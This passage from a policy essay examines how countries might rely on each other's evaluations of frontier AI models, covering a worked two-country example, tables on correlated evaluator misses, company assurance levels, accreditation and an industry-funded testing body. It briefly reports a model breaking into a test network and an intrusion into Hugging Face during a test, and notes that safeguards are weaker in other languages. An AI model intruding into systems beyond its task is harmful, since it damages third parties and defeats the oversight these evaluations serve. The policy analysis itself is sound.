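Governments could first require evaluations for the AI systems they buy, then raise the required level on a fixed schedule so that vendors can't settle at the first one. They also need to decide who is liable for a bad evaluation. The CCRA gives buyers no legal claim. According to the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories recognised that laws should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they did not say whether evaluators should share that responsibility.

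### One model, two countries

Suppose a developer in country A wants to sell a model in country B, where it would run through a local cloud company. A's experienced institute spent three weeks testing the model, and B receives its report, including most of the logs. B has a small institute, a different official language and hospitals with old computers.

| What A reports | What B should do | Reason |
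|---|---|---|
| The model broke into a test network in 6 of 10 attempts | Accept | The logs show it, and B needs to prepare its defences |
| The model gave no useful help with biological weapons in 200 attempts | Accept for now, and run a short test with other experts and prompts | A's testers may have missed a method that works |
| Safeguards blocked 97% of harmful requests in A's language | Retest in B's language | Safeguards can be much weaker in another language |
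| The model solved 40% of a set of office tasks | Rerun a sample on the local service | Different tools and memory can change the score greatly |
| A considers the overall risk acceptable | Decide for itself | B's hospitals are easier to attack |

The finding on biological weapons is less reassuring than it looks. If the model gave useful help 1.5% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) that all 200 attempts failed. At that rate, a malicious user who could make thousands of attempts would succeed many times.

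B lacks the resources to retest everything. The French institute, in a post that AISI summarises, advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision they need to inform and ask which results would change it. If B would allow the sale whether the model solved 30% or 50% of the office tasks, it can skip that test. It still needs to retest the safeguards, because a bad result there would change its decision.

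B should stop relying on A's results if any of the following happens:

- The developer changes the model, its tools, its memory or its safeguards in a way that could affect the finding.
- Someone gets a much more dangerous result from the same model.
- The model causes a serious incident, or nearly does.
- The result reaches its expiry date, perhaps after six months.
- A's institute does badly in a peer assessment, or A's government stops B's testers from using the model.

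The American ban on foreign users in June 2026 shows that the last of these can happen with little notice, even between allies. Instead of banning the model every time, B could keep it out of hospitals and power companies until B had repeated the affected tests, and let ordinary office users continue using it.

### What recognition costs in lost redundancy

If country B relies on country A's test instead of running its own, it may miss dangers that its own test would have caught. If each country's evaluator misses a given danger 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss it only 1% of the time.

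Mistakes are rarely unrelated, though. Two institutes that use the same questions, the same AI judge and the same software will often fail together. Let *s* be the chance that a shared fault makes both miss the danger, and *q* the chance that one evaluator misses it for its own reasons when there is no shared fault:

chance that both miss = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*²

The table keeps each evaluator's total rate of misses at 10% and changes how much of it comes from shared faults.

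| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss | Dangers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10 |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 31 |
| Half | 5.3% | 53 |
| All | 10.0% | 100 |

If one test misses 100 of every 1,000 dangers and two countries' tests make unrelated mistakes, relying on one test through mutual recognition would let through 90 more dangers than running both. If half of the misses have a common cause, it would let through only 47 more, because running both tests would still miss 53. A third country that repeated the same test would catch only two or three of those 53. More repeats could not bring the total below 50, because the shared fault would make every test miss the same 50 dangers.

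A smaller test that works differently can be better than a full repeat. If A's test misses 10% of dangers and B's misses 30% for unrelated reasons, together they miss 3% (0.1 × 0.3), or 30 per 1,000. Two tests as thorough as A's would miss 53 per 1,000 if half of their mistakes coincided. B would therefore do well to accept A's work and spend the savings on other methods, such as using human experts instead of automated prompts.

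Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and B blocks any model that either one flags, B will block nearly 10% of harmless models. All these rates are invented, since nobody knows how often real evaluators miss a danger or how often their mistakes coincide. Trials with planted abilities could estimate both.

### Graded levels for whole companies

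Brundage and colleagues would audit whole companies instead of single models. Auditors would look at internal use of AI, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the best of current practice, would be the baseline for frontier AI. They say the leading companies should aim soon for AAL-2, at which auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

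This covers dangers that a test of a released model can't find. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The best objection is that buyers will read the assurance level as a safety grade, as they did with EALs, and that companies will stop at whatever level the rules require. One reply is that the levels show outsiders how much the auditor had to take on trust, which a foreign government badly needs to know. That is a good reply to the concern about buyers, but it doesn't address the concern that companies will do only what is required.

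### Accreditation through existing networks

Governments could also use the existing accreditation system for laboratories that test food, steel and toys. National accreditation bodies inspect these laboratories and assess each other under a worldwide arrangement long run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. A country could add AI evaluators to this system without negotiating a new agreement.

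Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a method competently, but not that the method is any good, and many AI risks have no accepted method yet. Supporters could answer that accreditation can begin with automated tests, where the Network has already written guidance, and expand later. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities. This seems workable for routine tests, but it would be of little use to governments for the dangers that worry them most.

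### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis proposes an American body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by the securities industry and oversees stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train for them, and it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis hopes that other countries would eventually agree on shared standards.

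Fortune (2026) calls the idea of an industry-funded testing body politically astute, since the Trump administration has repeatedly said it doesn't want a licensing regime. Industry money would also attract testers whom governments struggle to hire. Taylor objects that the plan "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Nguyen and colleagues compare it with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry judge international standards.

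They would still keep the idea but change the funding. Neutral sources would fund the standards, industry would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Allied governments would have seats from the start. These changes could make the body worth relying on, though it would differ somewhat from what Hassabis proposed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Foreign governments would then have to trust the politicians who control the agency instead of its funders. The administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order had stalled.

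### Joint testing in place of recognition

Institutes could test important models together instead of accepting each other's results on trust. They would all see the raw data, and their staff would learn from each other. The Network's exercises have exposed errors that a single institute would probably have missed.

But joint testing is slow, and developers release new models every few months. If ten institutes must agree on every setting, they will finish few tests in time to affect a release. They may also all miss a problem that one of them would have caught by testing separately. Institutes needn't test every model jointly, though. One or two joint tests a year would show how often members disagree and whose reassuring findings the others should accept. Institutes would still recognize each other's findings, but with less risk of accepting a wrong one.

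### Reliance on a few strong institutes

Many countries will never have a large AI institute and could rely on two or three that do. Half of the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) already rely on foreign certification bodies in this way. This arrangement would be quick to set up and would suit a field where expertise is scarce.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers who should write the standards. It rates a small group of like-minded countries high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, and gives a globally inclusive process the opposite ratings. It suggests using different groups for different jobs, such as having the small group set safety thresholds.

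The strongest objection to relying on foreign evaluations is that dependent countries would inherit every mistake and could lose access overnight. They may also not see all the evidence. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some categories of information from the rest of the Network. A good foreign test is still better than no test, and a small country can reduce the risk by relying on at least two institutes with different methods and by testing safeguards in its own language.

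### Whether the analogy misleads

Some critics would reject any comparison with certified products. Microsoft concedes that no field fits AI perfectly but finds genome editing and nanoscience helpful comparisons, because their risks also depend on how people use the technology. Experts in those fields found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract. If the same is true of AI, a certificate for a general-purpose model would mean little, and evaluators should instead test each use, such as a hospital's diagnostic assistant.

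This point is serious for errors in ordinary use but less so for the most dangerous abilities. A model that can break into a well-defended network poses a risk whether its customer is a hospital or a bank. Governments could reasonably test models for such abilities once and leave the rest to those who oversee each use.

A more basic difference is that a faulty firewall mainly harms the people who install it, so B is fairly safe from its flaws if it refuses to admit it. But a dangerous AI model in A can attack computers in B even if nobody in B has bought it. This can happen before the model is released, as the Hugging Face intrusion did during a test. A system that only decides which foreign products may enter a market can't prevent such attacks. B would also need a say in how A supervises models before release, or at least a prompt warning when something goes wrong.

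The analogy therefore describes the danger poorly, but it is more useful for understanding the people involved in assurance regimes. As in cybersecurity, AI evaluators can want repeat business, governments can hide embarrassing results, and buyers can read too much into a certificate.
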